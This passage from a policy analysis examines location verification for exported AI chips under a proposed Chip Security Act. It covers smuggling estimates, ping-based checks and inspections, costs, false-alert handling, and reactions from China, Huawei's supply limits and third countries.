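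Violators could be punished under the Export Control Reform Act, which allows civil penalties of up to twice the value of the transaction. For the 2,400 chips in the Malaysian case, at $30,000 each, the maximum would be $144 million. Individuals can go to prison for up to 20 years. These penalties would deter a neocloud with assets in the United States far more than a shell company with none.

The Secretary could also waive any part of the section, but only after finding that the mechanisms unduly burden American competitiveness, that they are inconsistent with national security, and that other export-control powers have failed to deal with competition from foreign chips the rule doesn't cover. Congress would get 30 days' notice and a detailed quantitative analysis. A Secretary could weaken the requirement much more easily by writing a mild rule than by issuing a waiver.

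### How much smuggling there is to stop

Nobody counts smuggled chips directly, so researchers estimate the number from reported deals and other indirect evidence. Epoch AI quotes a figure of more than 100,000 A100s and H100s smuggled into China in 2024, but the uncertainty is large. A 2025 CNAS report by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist put the number for that year between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of 140,000.

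Individual cases make the bottom of the range look too low. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a *New York Times* report of a vendor arranging a shipment worth more than $100 million in Shenzhen, China. It also cites a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 AI chips, worth $300 million, went to Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company in six months. A few deals of that size to China would total more than 10,000 chips.

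CSIS reports a larger estimate, that more than 1 million deliberately weakened Nvidia chips have reached China through grey markets since October 2022. Nvidia designed weakened models that it could legally sell in China, which makes it hard to know how many of those chips count as smuggled, so the estimate should not be added to the 140,000.

If all 140,000 chips were H100s, they would make up 0.7 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, but about 14 per cent of what Chinese companies owned. Location checks would therefore target China's supply and have almost no effect on the world total.

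### CSET's assessment

In September 2026 Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published *Tracking AI Chips*, which assesses whether location verification is worth having. The paper concludes that the United States could deploy it at a "feasible but non-trivial cost", and that the checks would help enforcement by giving investigators leads and making smuggling more expensive. It also warns that the method has significant shortcomings that have received too little attention.

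CSET judged each method on verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. It found ping-based checks and physical inspections the most feasible. It rated pings as more robust than inventory software, video inspections, inspections in which the owner mails the chip to an inspector, and other ways of locating a chip remotely.

The criteria help to explain the ranking. An owner can make video calls as often as needed, but the inspector sees only what the camera shows and has to trust the owner about where the room is. Sending a chip by post proves that the owner still has it, but not where it was the week before, and the chip can't be used in transit. An inventory program reports whatever its operator has typed in, as with the zone labels in Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence.

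Of the four, accuracy matters least for detecting chips in China. CSET's best case is accuracy to about 20 miles, and a signal in fibre makes that round trip in 0.32 ms. Each millisecond of uncertainty about how long the chip takes to sign its reply adds another 100 km of error. Even with an error of several milliseconds, the result would still distinguish Singapore from southern China, but it would be useless near a land border with a restricted country.

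An inspector in the building, by contrast, can read serial numbers and see whether a server is a dummy, but has to travel there every time. CSET expects pings to become cheaper than inspections as the number of chips grows. It wants to use both, with pings covering every chip and inspectors visiting where the pings suggest a problem.

The gain from combining pings with inspections can be large. Suppose that BIS can carry out 100 inspections a year and that 1,000 foreign data centres hold covered chips. If it picks sites at random, a site with diverted chips has a 10 per cent chance of being inspected. If pings clear 800 of the sites and every site with diverted chips is among the other 200, that chance rises to 50 per cent. The numbers are invented, but they show how pings can make inspections more effective even if they prove nothing by themselves.

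CSET advises against requiring pings at the start. Each responsible company would first choose its own method, which would give industry time to develop and test several. After this trial period, BIS could mandate whichever worked best or continue to let companies choose.

Two other recommendations would centralise the system. One organisation would be responsible for knowing where each chip should be and checking that it is there, even after several changes of owner. This could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party. Tracking would then continue if a shell company that owned the chip closed. CSET also recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the landmark and reporting servers, to avoid conflicts of interest.

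Letting companies choose their own method weakens the trial. Honest companies will want something cheap and reliable, but smugglers will choose whichever method is easiest to fool, so the trial will be least informative where diversion is most likely. The House wording lets the Secretary avoid this by setting different mechanisms for different regions and companies. Commerce could let hyperscalers choose their method while requiring pings from the first day for new buyers in countries with a high risk of diversion.

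### What it would cost

The published cost figures look inconsistent because they cover different things. IAPS interviewed seven academics for its 2024 work and concluded that a software-only check would be fairly cheap. Its estimate of under $1 million is the one-time cost for one designer to write and test the firmware. The later estimate of $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year covers running the landmark servers.

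Neither figure includes the people who follow up failed checks, the time data-centre staff spend on dropped connections, or firmware for AMD's, Google's and Amazon's chips. These may well cost more than the servers, which would explain why CSET calls the cost non-trivial.

A better measure is the cost of each diversion that the system prevents. With the servers at the top estimate of $12.5 million a year, and nothing else counted, it would be:

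| Chips smuggled per year without the check | If the check stops 1% | If the check stops 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $125,000 per chip | $12,500 per chip |
| 140,000 | About $8,900 per chip | About $890 per chip |

At the median smuggling estimate, the servers look cheap even if the checks stop few diversions. If the low estimate were right and the checks stopped one diversion in a hundred, the government would spend about four times a chip's price for each one it kept out of China. A better estimate of smuggling would therefore help more in judging the law than a better estimate of server prices.

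The one-year deadline is less of an obstacle than it seems. IAPS thought the firmware might take six months. Avellar and Grunewald list verification methods that the government could put in place in about a year, including ping-based checks.

### Objections and replies

Of the objections, security worries chip customers most. Any new function in firmware gives attackers something to probe, and customers are particularly suspicious of a function that a foreign government requires. Supporters reply that a location check uses keys and signatures already in the chip and needs no power to change or stop what the chip does. The House wording also says that the section does not direct the Secretary to require anything that would meaningfully undermine a chip's cybersecurity. This answers most of the worry about the chip, but much less of the worry about the registry, which would list where every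 advanced AI chip outside the United States is and who uses it. That list would interest thieves and foreign militaries, so Commerce would have to protect it at least as carefully as the keys.

The Semiconductor Industry Association fears that mandates will cost American companies foreign sales. A statute would bind every American designer, so they would risk losing sales mainly to Huawei, and the possible loss is limited. Buyers outside the United States and China account for about 18 per cent of deliveries. If a tenth of them left because of a location check, worldwide sales would fall by about 2 per cent.

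The law might also increase chip sales. Commerce's first report to Congress must include any recommendations for allowing exports of chips with the mechanisms to more countries. Those recommendations would not be binding, so the industry is right not to count on the extra sales yet. If Commerce announced in the final rule that chips with a signed location check would get faster licences, the objection would be much weaker.

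Privacy depends on what the system collects. A timed reply gives a rough distance and reveals nothing about the customer's data or model. Fleet Intelligence collects far more, including how busy each GPU is, and a company could reasonably refuse to let a regulator see that. Some countries also restrict the export of data about systems on their territory. The House wording would require Commerce to explain, in its proposed rules, how the rules apply in countries with privacy or data-localisation laws. The simplest way to respect those laws is to collect only the chip's identity, the measured time and the result.

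Industry groups also object to a mandate before anyone has tested the mechanisms at scale. The demand for testing is fair, even though Foster's account of his talks with Nvidia answers the narrower doubt about feasibility. The House wording gives Commerce 210 days to assess the options, with much consultation but no required testing. It then leaves 95 days between the proposed and final rules, barely enough to read the comments and revise the text. Commerce should use the first 210 days for a trial on chips in several countries, including some behind poor connections, and publish the share of compliant chips that fail. A high failure rate would be a good reason to start with a smaller group of buyers, but not to wait for a perfect method, since CSET's trial period would supply the missing evidence.

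Rehman, who has no legal background and presents the essay as a quick reading of the bill, points out that the bill calls the audits "periodic", so an inspector could come on the same date every year. An owner who knew the date could borrow chips for the day or set up dummy servers. Nuclear inspectors make surprise visits for this reason. The wording doesn't stop Commerce from doing the same, so the final rule can fix this problem.

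Unannounced inspections have an advantage over scheduled ones. If inspectors visit a tenth of sites each year without warning, an owner who diverts chips and hides it for three years has a 27 per cent chance of a visit. Annual inspections on a known date would bring three visits in that time, but a careful owner might pass all of them.

Rehman also complains that the deadlines are too long for a technology that changes as fast as AI. Commerce could act before the deadlines, but it has little reason to unless Congress keeps asking.

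Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* doubts that location is worth knowing. A GPU in Singapore might be running cloud services for an American company or training models in a cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China, and its location would not show which. That is correct, but the example describes renting, while the Act is aimed at smuggling. The defence bill deals with renting separately. It would make Commerce require licences for remote access to AI chips, according to Chris McGuire, a former White House official cited by Shepardson and Freifeld. The article also argues that real-time tracking is not feasible at scale, but export enforcement doesn't need it, because a weekly check would reveal a missing server soon enough to start an investigation.

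### Checking or paperwork

Two companies could both comply with the House amendment as worded and still give BIS very different amounts of information. One could send a yearly letter stating that all its chips are accounted for. The other could let an independent company send each chip a new challenge every week, and BIS would learn within days about any chip that failed to respond. Commerce's final rule will determine which practice becomes normal.

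The clause on failures matters most in that rule. If companies must report every chip that fails a check, by serial number and within a fixed time, BIS can compare the report with sales records and send someone to investigate. Under voluntary reporting, a company that lost chips could choose not to tell BIS. The amendment also allows "reasonable time" to verify or repair a mechanism. If that meant 90 days, a smuggler could claim to be fixing a broken connection and have the chips in China long before the first report was due.

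Signed replies from the chips are better evidence than a company's own spreadsheet. An audit is stronger evidence if the auditor chooses the date, reads serial numbers directly from the chips and does not depend on the owner for future business. A rule that accepts an owner's declaration from any company with a clean record would accept one from most shell companies, because a new company has no record.

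Funding is another sign of whether Commerce plans to use the information it collects. If a rule requires thousands of companies to file reports but BIS gets no new staff to read them, most of the reports will go unread. Transformer describes the agency's enforcement resources as extremely constrained. CSET's design would need a certified operator for the servers and inspectors to follow up leads, so a budget that funds neither would show that Commerce was not planning to use the results.

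Once the rule is in force, the number of reported failures may be the most informative figure. If the rule covers a million chips and 1 per cent of them break, lose their connection or miss a firmware update in a year, BIS should receive about 10,000 failure reports, nearly all of them innocent. If it receives none, the most likely explanation is that nobody is checking.

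## Reaching the chips already in use, and checking coverage

Under the June wording of the House bill, a chip already in a foreign data centre would need no location check until someone moved it or transferred it to a new owner. If the world's AI computing power has grown in line with Epoch AI's latest estimate, the chips in use rose from the equivalent of about 20 million H100s at the end of 2025 to about 50 million a year later. A firmware update can add a mechanism to existing chips. The alternative is to build it only into new chips and wait for them to outnumber the old ones, much as Windows 11 left older PCs outside its TPM rule until their owners replaced them.

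### Updating old chips or waiting for new ones

Firmware can only use what the silicon already contains, which is enough for ping-based location checks and perhaps for some other functions. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests firmware that would stop an existing chip from working unless the manufacturer or a regulator periodically authorised it. This would give chips already sold a form of expiring licence, though the idea is much less developed than location checks.

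Nvidia's Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations of data-centre chips have usable keys. It is doubtful whether Ampere, the generation before Hopper, does. According to The Standard, an Nvidia official told Reuters in December 2025 that Blackwell had more security features for attestation than Hopper or Ampere, and that Nvidia was examining options for the two older generations. Nvidia made the A100, the main Ampere chip, until 2024, so many are probably still running.

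An owner might accept the update and later remove it. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues list several ways to show that required firmware stays installed. The update could make it infeasible to turn off the feature that restricts the chip to signed code. A counter in the hardware could record any firmware change. A verifier could also request signed firmware reports at random times, with a deadline too short for the owner to reload the approved version first. The last method looks easiest for a regulator that already pings the chips, because one message can test both location and firmware.

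A trustworthy meter needs new hardware. Critics of the Chip Security Act's first deadline, cited by Transformer, say major changes to a chip's architecture typically take two to three years. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a possible alternative, a guarded processor fitted alongside an existing AI chip. Development would take one to two years, and mass production and fitting perhaps another year. That is hardly faster than changing the chip itself, but the added processor could also cover chips already in use.

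| Route | What it can add | Time needed | Chips it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware update | Location checks, perhaps expiring licences | About six months | Those without a usable key, and those whose owners refuse |
| Guarded processor fitted to old chips | Protected metering | Two to three years | Those that nobody can find |
| New chip design | Protected metering | Two to three years before the first sale | All those sold earlier |

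Fitting hardware to old chips requires someone to find each chip and open the server. To find the chips, the regulator would have to rely on owners' reports, intelligence work and whistleblowers, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes as less reliable than controlling new chips at the factory. Owners who would hide chips from a location check would also hide them from the technicians sent to fit the hardware.

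Delay matters because the world's stock of AI computing power grows by about 8 per cent a month. If a designer started work today on a chip that went on sale in two and a half years, the world would by then have about ten times as much computing power as now, all without the new function. A designer can avoid most of that delay for location checks by shipping firmware now and putting the meter in its next chip.

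### How fast new chips outnumber old ones

Suppose that every chip sold after a starting date has the mechanism, and that total computing power doubles every *d* months. After *t* months, the share that comes from older chips is

old share = 2<sup>−*t*/*d*</sup>

If the doubling time is 10 months, older chips make up 2<sup>−2.4</sup>, or about 19 per cent, of the total after two years. If a firmware update reaches 60 per cent of those older chips, about 8 per cent of the total stays uncovered. Nvidia could reach roughly 60 per cent by updating all its own chips, with the other designers doing nothing.

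The latest estimate, published in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* in October 2026, puts growth slightly higher. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months. After several years of steady growth in sales, total capacity grows at nearly the same rate, and Epoch AI found that it rose 2.6 times in the latest year. At 2.5 times a year, the old share falls to 16 per cent after two years and the uncovered share to about 6 per cent.

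Both results assume that no chip is ever retired. Estimates of how long AI chips last vary widely. *Lifespan of AI Chips*, from Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, puts their useful life at one to three years, based partly on a claim by an unnamed Google architect. Nvidia defends an estimate of four to six years, according to an AFP report on SpaceDaily. The report also cites a Meta study that found an annual failure rate of 9 per cent. The blogger Sean Goedecke collects evidence that chips last longer. The head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that it had never retired an A100 server, and Google has claimed to run eight-year-old TPUs at full use.

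The longer estimates look more convincing for physical survival, since at Meta's failure rate 83 per cent of chips would still be working after two years. The table shows how much the answer depends on this and on growth:

| Assumption | Old chips' share after two years | Uncovered if firmware reaches 60% of them |
|---|---|---|
| Total doubles every 10 months, no retirement | 19% | 8% |
| Growth of 2.5 times a year, no retirement | 16% | 6% |
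| Same growth, 9% of old chips fail for good each year | 14% | 5% |
| Same growth, every chip retires after three years | 10% | 4% |
| Sales stop growing on the starting date, no retirement | 35% | 14% |

The old chips' share depends more on sales growth than on how long chips last. If every chip lasted exactly six years, the share would still be about 16 per cent, but if sales stayed at their starting level, it would be more than twice that. Epoch AI sees some evidence that growth is already slowing, though the change is not statistically significant and may be a lull before Nvidia's next generation arrives in volume.

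These are shares of computing power, but a regulator has to keep track of the chips themselves. Old chips make up a larger share of the chip count, because each new generation is more powerful. If a new chip is on average twice as fast as an old one, the old chips that provide 16 per cent of computing power make up 28 per cent of all chips.

Even as the percentage falls, a large amount of computing power remains uncovered. Starting from the equivalent of 50 million H100s, a firmware update that reached 60 per cent would miss 20 million. Two years later, those 20 million would be only 6 per cent of a total above 300 million, but they would still equal the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. For comparison, Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips to China in 2024 and 2025 in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an interview with a CSET researcher.

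Owners who refuse the update are also not a random sample, and honest data centres may even supply their chips. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* argues that a provider short of electricity does better to replace old chips with new ones that earn several times as much per kilowatt. The old chips are then worth little to that provider but a good deal to a buyer who can't legally get new ones. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, found that restricted Nvidia chips were still reaching China through university purchases and shipments via South-East Asia.

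Suppose that buyers who want to avoid checks hold 10 per cent of the world's computing power, and that this share gradually comes to include all of the uncovered 6.4 per cent. Coverage would then be almost 94 per cent worldwide but 36 per cent among these buyers. The retirements in the table help only if the old chips are scrapped, since a chip sold to one of these buyers is still in use.

### What to count at each stage

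Each of the four stages of adoption (present, enabled, checked and relied on) needs its own figure and its own records:

| Stage | What to count | Records needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Chips sold with a usable key | Designer's sales records, by model | Includes chips on which nobody has enabled the function |
| Enabled | Chips with the required firmware and software | Chip registry and signed firmware reports | Owners can remove the software later |
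| Checked | Chips that gave a valid signed reply in, say, the past 30 days | Check-in logs from whoever runs the landmark servers | A missing reply has many innocent causes |
| Relied on | Failures that led to an inquiry, a visit or a refused licence | Case files and inspection results | Few cases, often confidential |

The number of chips sold is somewhat too high a total for the third row, because a chip can take months to start work after delivery. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, about 16 million were running if the delay was one quarter and about 12 million if it was two. So even a check that reached every running chip would have covered only 60 to 80 per cent of those sold. A regulator who treated the rest as missing would have wrongly included millions of chips that were still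 in crates or unfinished data centres.

Check-in logs don't include chips that never enrolled, so the regulator needs a list from another source to find them. Epoch AI's *AI chips* lists the organization's chip-import database, which uses customs records to estimate how much computing power each country has received. A regulator with access to detailed customs data could compare the chips each importer declared with those in the registry. If an importer had declared 5,000 chips and only 3,000 were registered, investigators could ask it about the other 2,000.

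The registry could be a fairly simple table. Each chip's entry would hold its serial number, the public key used to check its signature, its owner, its expected location and the date of its last valid reply. Keeping the owner and location up to date through several sales would be harder. CNAS (2025) proposed that BIS use its existing powers to require notice of every export, re-export and change of ownership of a controlled chip. If BIS did this, it could build most of the registry without a new law, but it would still depend on sellers to report truthfully. A chip's entry should therefore count as confirmed only after the chip has replied from its new location.

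A regulator could then calculate coverage for each group of buyers, including the first-time buyers in high-risk countries whom a world average hides.

### A thousand alerts a day

Suppose that a regulator checks a million chips every day, and that each check has a 0.1 per cent chance of wrongly flagging a chip that hasn't been diverted. The system would then produce about 1,000 false alerts a day. If smugglers divert 1,000 chips over the year, about three real cases would appear each day among the false ones. No agency could investigate every alert, and its staff would probably stop trying to after a few weeks.

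Repeating the check greatly reduces false alerts. If mistakes on different days are independent, the chance that a chip that has not been smuggled fails two days running is 0.1 per cent of 0.1 per cent, or one in a million. That leaves about one false alert a day alongside the three real ones. Waiting for a third failure would cut false alerts to about one every three years, but would give the smuggler two days' head start.

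IAPS similarly recommends comparing measurements over hours or days and flagging only chips with a consistent pattern of suspicious readings. The landmark server would also ping the chip about 20 times in each check and use the shortest delay. If congestion slowed half of all pings at random, it would slow all 20 only about once in a million checks.

But many mistakes are not independent. A damaged cable can cut off a whole data centre for a week, and ordinary firewalls block outside pings unless the owner changes the settings. In such cases the same chips fail the check every day, so repeating it does not help.

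Sorting alerts by site helps the regulator decide which ones need urgent attention. If one broken connection stops 1,000 chips in a building from replying, the regulator gets 1,000 alerts but needs to make only one phone call. It is more worrying if 40 chips stop replying while the other 960 in the building continue, because the connection evidently works. The regulator should also act quickly if every chip at a new buyer's only site stops replying at once, since a shell company can ship its whole stock elsewhere in a single move.

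Someone then has to check, by video or in person. Avellar and Grunewald warn that an owner could use AI to fake the video. BIS can't make many visits itself, and Avellar and Grunewald say the $450 million the administration requested for the agency for the 2027 financial year would not fully close its resource gap. Independent auditors accredited by BIS could do some of the work, but no accreditation system exists yet.

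CSET prefers pings to routine inspections partly because of a cost model. Tavenner reports that CSET's researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and that physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings did. The results are only as reliable as the model's assumptions about how often smugglers fool each method, which nobody has measured in the field.

### Chips that can't answer

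For data centres without an internet connection, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund suggests periodic on-site audits. An auditor could check a random sample instead of every chip. At a site with 10,000 chips, the auditor could pick 100 at random from the registry and use a portable device to send each one a challenge to sign. If 5 per cent of the site's chips were missing, the sample would have a more than 99 per cent chance of including at least one of them. If only 1 per cent were missing, the chance would be 63 per cent. Owners should have to apply for offline status before they disconnect, because smugglers would otherwise claim it afterwards.

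Chips in storage don't report either, and there can be a great many of them. *Where Are the Chips Now?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200s were sitting in Hong Kong, pending Beijing's approval of large-scale imports. That is up to six times as many chips as Nvidia said its monitoring tool covered. A warehouse inspector could count the crates and check their seals. The registry should record a date by which each stored chip will be running, so that any chip still not reporting after that date is followed up.

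Chips are easiest to lose track of when they are resold. A workable rule would hold the seller responsible until the chip has given a valid reply from the buyer's registered site. The seller would then have a reason to find out whether the buyer has a data centre.

Repairs would create far more paperwork than smuggling. At a 9 per cent annual failure rate, a million chips would have 90,000 failures a year, or about 250 a day, and some of the failed chips go to another country for repair. An owner could also report a smuggled chip as broken. To prevent this, the registry could keep a failed chip on the owner's account until the server maker or chip designer confirms receiving it.

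Reported failure rates can reveal large frauds even without that confirmation. A site with 10,000 chips should have about 900 failures a year, or 9 per cent. If the owner diverted 2,400 chips, the number in the Malaysian case, and reported them all as broken, the rate would rise to about 33 per cent. Diverting 100 chips would raise it only to about 10 per cent, which would look like chance variation.

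Fires, thefts and bankruptcies also remove chips from their registered locations. A police report or insurance claim is some evidence of a loss, but the chip may still exist. The registry should list it as missing rather than scrapped, and the regulator should keep watching for replies signed with the chip's key. In a bankruptcy, creditors may take the chips and sell them within weeks, so the duty to report a transfer has to apply to creditors too.

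### When the wrong device answers

People with physical access to a chip may be able to steal its key and use it to let another device answer in the chip's place. The designer can revoke a key once it knows of the theft, as *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes, but a careful thief leaves no obvious sign. One proposed solution is hardware fingerprinting, which identifies a chip by small differences in its silicon.

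The idea comes partly from research on web privacy. Laor, Mehanna and colleagues showed in *DRAWNAPART* (2022) that a website could tell apart GPUs of the same model by slight differences in the speed of their processing units. Tee and Happel adapted the approach to location checks. Before a chip is sold, its maker runs a test program with many starting numbers, called seeds, and records the results. Later, a trusted server sends the chip one of these seeds, and the chip must run the program and return a matching result in time. The server uses each seed only once, so an old answer can't be reused.

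This suits new chips better than old ones, because a maker knows which chip is on its test bench, while an owner registering a chip years after buying it could substitute another. Registration would also take time. In Tee and Happel's trial, each seed took eight runs of about 2.9 seconds. At that rate, registering a chip for five years of daily checks, which need 1,825 seeds, would take nearly 12 hours of testing. Registering it for weekly checks would take less than two hours.

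Fingerprinting made no errors in the trial of 24 chips, but the 95 per cent confidence interval for its accuracy extends down to 98.5 per cent. At that accuracy, it would misidentify 15,000 of a million chips in every round. Tee and Happel also have yet to show that fingerprints survive transport, ageing and changes in temperature. Fingerprinting could already be worth trying as a second test on chips already suspected for other reasons, where an occasional error would do less harm.

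### Signs that adoption is nominal

A company or government can report high adoption while hardly anyone checks the chips. Several signs would give this away:

- The published figure counts chips that "support" the mechanism, with no figure for how many replied in the past month.
- Reports give the number of chips that passed but not the number sold, so nobody can calculate a share.
- Coverage is high among hyperscalers, and there is no separate figure for resellers or first-time buyers.
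- Many chips have been "under repair", "offline" or "in transit" for more than a few months.
- The number of alerts falls sharply after the operator loosens the distance limit, rather than after owners fix their connections.
- Customs records show many more chips entering a country than the registry lists there.
- Chips fail the check repeatedly and their owners keep receiving new ones.

Most of these signs depend on records that companies would rather keep private, but a regulator can also test the system directly. It could disconnect 50 chips at one site and move another 50 to a different country, with the owner's agreement but without telling whoever runs the checks. It would then record how many days passed before anyone called the owner, and whether the caller knew which chips were missing.

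## Adoption by rival and third countries

A US regulator can threaten to block the next chip order of a neocloud in Malaysia. It has much less leverage over a government that would rather go without American chips than let the US track their location. China has come closest to giving up American chips, though tracking is only one of its reasons.

### From the H20 to the H200

In mid-July 2025 the Trump administration lifted a ban, then about three months old, on selling China the H20, a weakened chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the chip. The regulator noted that US lawmakers had called for tracking functions in exported chips. It also said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technologies were mature, according to TRT World. Nvidia answered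 that its chips had no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely, according to CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips*.

A summons is not normally a penalty under Chinese law, as Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* points out, so Nvidia could still sell the H20. But by late August, Beijing had told technology companies to stop buying H20s because of national security concerns, according to *China Gets Closer to Finding Its Own Nvidia* (Ren, 2025). In November 2025, TrendForce's *SMIC Reportedly Rations Output as China Faces Widening AI Chip Crunch* (2025) relayed a report that Beijing had ordered all state-backed data centres to use only domestic AI chips.

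In January 2026 the United States eased its licensing policy for the H200, a much stronger chip, and it later approved sales to ten Chinese companies. This time Beijing held back the imports. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) attributes this to China's reluctance to rely more on American technology. In July Chinese officials reportedly told some companies that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total. The officials wanted companies to prioritize Chinese chips for running finished models.

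By early November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong. On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had sold China $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products in the previous quarter but was no longer shipping them. She did not explain why, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

### Tracking fears, export bans and industrial policy

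China began turning to its own chips before anyone in Congress proposed tracking American ones. After the 2022 export controls, H100s became scarce in China, which drove demand for Huawei's Ascend 910B, according to *Huawei Rises as Key AI Chip Supplier Amid U.S. Export Bans*. The H20 ban in spring 2025 then put pressure on Huawei to produce more of its newer 910C, Asia Times reported at the time. Senator Cotton introduced the tracking proposal, the Chip Security Act, that May.

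Later events also suggest that tracking was not the main cause. Between August 2025 and July 2026, a House committee approved the Act and Nvidia released Fleet Intelligence, which should have made a government worried mainly about tracking stricter. Beijing instead became slightly more lenient about Nvidia chips for training, where Chinese chips have the most trouble replacing them, even though a backdoor would be no less dangerous there than elsewhere.

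Chinese companies don't seem very afraid of Nvidia's chips. In October Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of a less powerful Nvidia graphics card that US rules allow, with a list price of over $35 billion. By the end of that month, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier.

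However, the companies' appetite is weak evidence about the government's fears. Whatever its industrial plans, any government would have good reason to worry about a foreign rival that could switch off its data centres. Chinese officials do not publish how they weigh these motives, so nobody can quantify them. Export bans probably created the demand for substitutes, and industrial policy sustained it. Fears of tracking probably affected the timing of the H20 guidance and gave Beijing a reason it could state publicly. CSIS notes that Beijing had already used earlier export controls to justify large investments in the Chinese chipmakers Biren and Moore Threads, and expects it to use tracking requirements in the same way.

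If Washington dropped every tracking proposal tomorrow, most of Beijing's limits would therefore probably remain. By the same reasoning, American designers would lose few sales in China to a location check beyond those already lost. The check would also achieve little on chips sold there under licence, because a ping accurate to 20 miles at best could not distinguish Alibaba's data centre from a military one in the same city.

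### What Huawei can supply

Beijing can refuse American chips more easily if Huawei can replace them. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei can replace only a small share of them. The table compares the two companies' 2026 output, and Huawei's most powerful chip with Nvidia's B300, a Blackwell chip. Nvidia's 2026 output also includes chips from the newer Rubin generation. Speeds are in petaflops (thousand trillion operations per second).

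| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips in 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Their computing power, in H100-equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |
| Chip compared below | Ascend 950DT | B300 |
| Peak speed in 4-bit arithmetic | 2 petaflops | 13.5 petaflops |
| Memory speed, in terabytes per second | 4 | 8 |
| Approximate price | $20,000 | $40,000 |

Huawei's output is less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's. Its share of the computing actually done is probably lower still, because the less mature software for its chips uses less of their capacity. At the prices in the table, a buyer gets about 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar from Nvidia, but the same memory speed per dollar. Running a finished model often depends more on memory speed than on arithmetic, which may be why Beijing steers companies towards Chinese chips for that work. But the 950DT makes up only about a fifth of Huawei's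 2026 production, and half of the total is a version with much slower memory.

High-bandwidth memory is the main bottleneck. Huawei has relied on stockpiled and smuggled memory from foreign makers, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. With Chinese memory alone, Huawei's output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much usable memory as China's domestic supply that year, its output would reach about 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

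An H200 does arithmetic at the same speed as an H100, so the chips waiting in Hong Kong have about two-thirds of the computing power of all the chips Huawei will make in 2026. Beijing has left them there even though Chinese companies are short of computing power. It is evidently willing to give up a lot of computing power for self-reliance, and a milder American location check would not change that.

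Huawei's limits matter even more for third countries. If these countries receive 18 per cent of Nvidia's 2026 output, their share of all deliveries since 2022, they will get about 4.1 million H100-equivalents. Huawei could replace about a fifth of that by exporting its entire production, which would leave none for its customers in China. Exporting a tenth of its production would replace about 2 per cent. For the next two years at least, a country that rejects American conditions cannot get most of its chips from Huawei instead.

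CSIS expects companies in Europe and Israel to benefit too, because buyers may see their chips as politically neutral. None of these companies is among the five designers that supply most of the world's AI computing power, so the risk to American designers is longer-term.

### What third countries gain and give up

The US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 shows why a Malaysian company might want its chips checked. Its new licence requirement for Malaysia and four other countries exempts buyers headquartered in the United States, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An American cloud company can bring chips into Johor if the exporter reports the shipment, but a Malaysian-owned neocloud there has to apply for a licence and wait. The wait may be long. The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian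 countries, including Singapore* (2026) reported that when Nvidia stopped server shipments to four of these countries, it was unclear whether the halt was temporary.

Suppose the neocloud has ordered 10,000 chips and can rent each one out for $2 an hour, 70 per cent of the time. Every month of delay costs it about $10 million in revenue. If accepting a location check brought a licence three months sooner, the neocloud would gain about $30 million. The check itself costs under $1 a chip each year, so the neocloud has no financial reason to refuse it.

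The three cases differ mainly in what the buyer could get without a check:

| | Position under the November rule | What accepting checks could bring | What it would cost in control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | Named as a diversion risk | Faster licences for local companies, which now compete with exempt American ones | A US agency could learn where local companies keep their chips |
| Gulf states | In country groups for which the rule restores a licence requirement | Approval of larger orders | The same, for data centres that the state may own or use |
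| India | No new licence requirement | Little now; some protection against a later one | Foreign checks on chips it can already buy freely |

India has the weakest reason to volunteer. Its best argument is that location checks could make wider export controls less likely, as O'Gara and colleagues point out. But India would give up some control to avoid a restriction that may never come.

A location check also doesn't settle other disputes about control. A Malaysian company could prove the location of every chip and still lose its largest customer if that customer is Chinese. The November rule is meant to stop Chinese companies from getting around export controls by renting chips in third countries (BIS, 2026). Data centres that already provided Chinese companies with large amounts of computing power have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence or face export restrictions. Nvidia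 reportedly goes further and wants its foreign cloud customers to earn at least 51 per cent of their revenue outside China (Udinmwen, 2026).

Third countries also have to consider how long an American promise will last. A data centre may operate for ten years or more, but the Biden administration's offer of approved-operator status lasted four months. A government that accepted monitoring in return for faster licences could find that the monitoring continued after the faster licences stopped. It should therefore ask for a single agreement covering both, under which the duty to report ends if the faster licences do.

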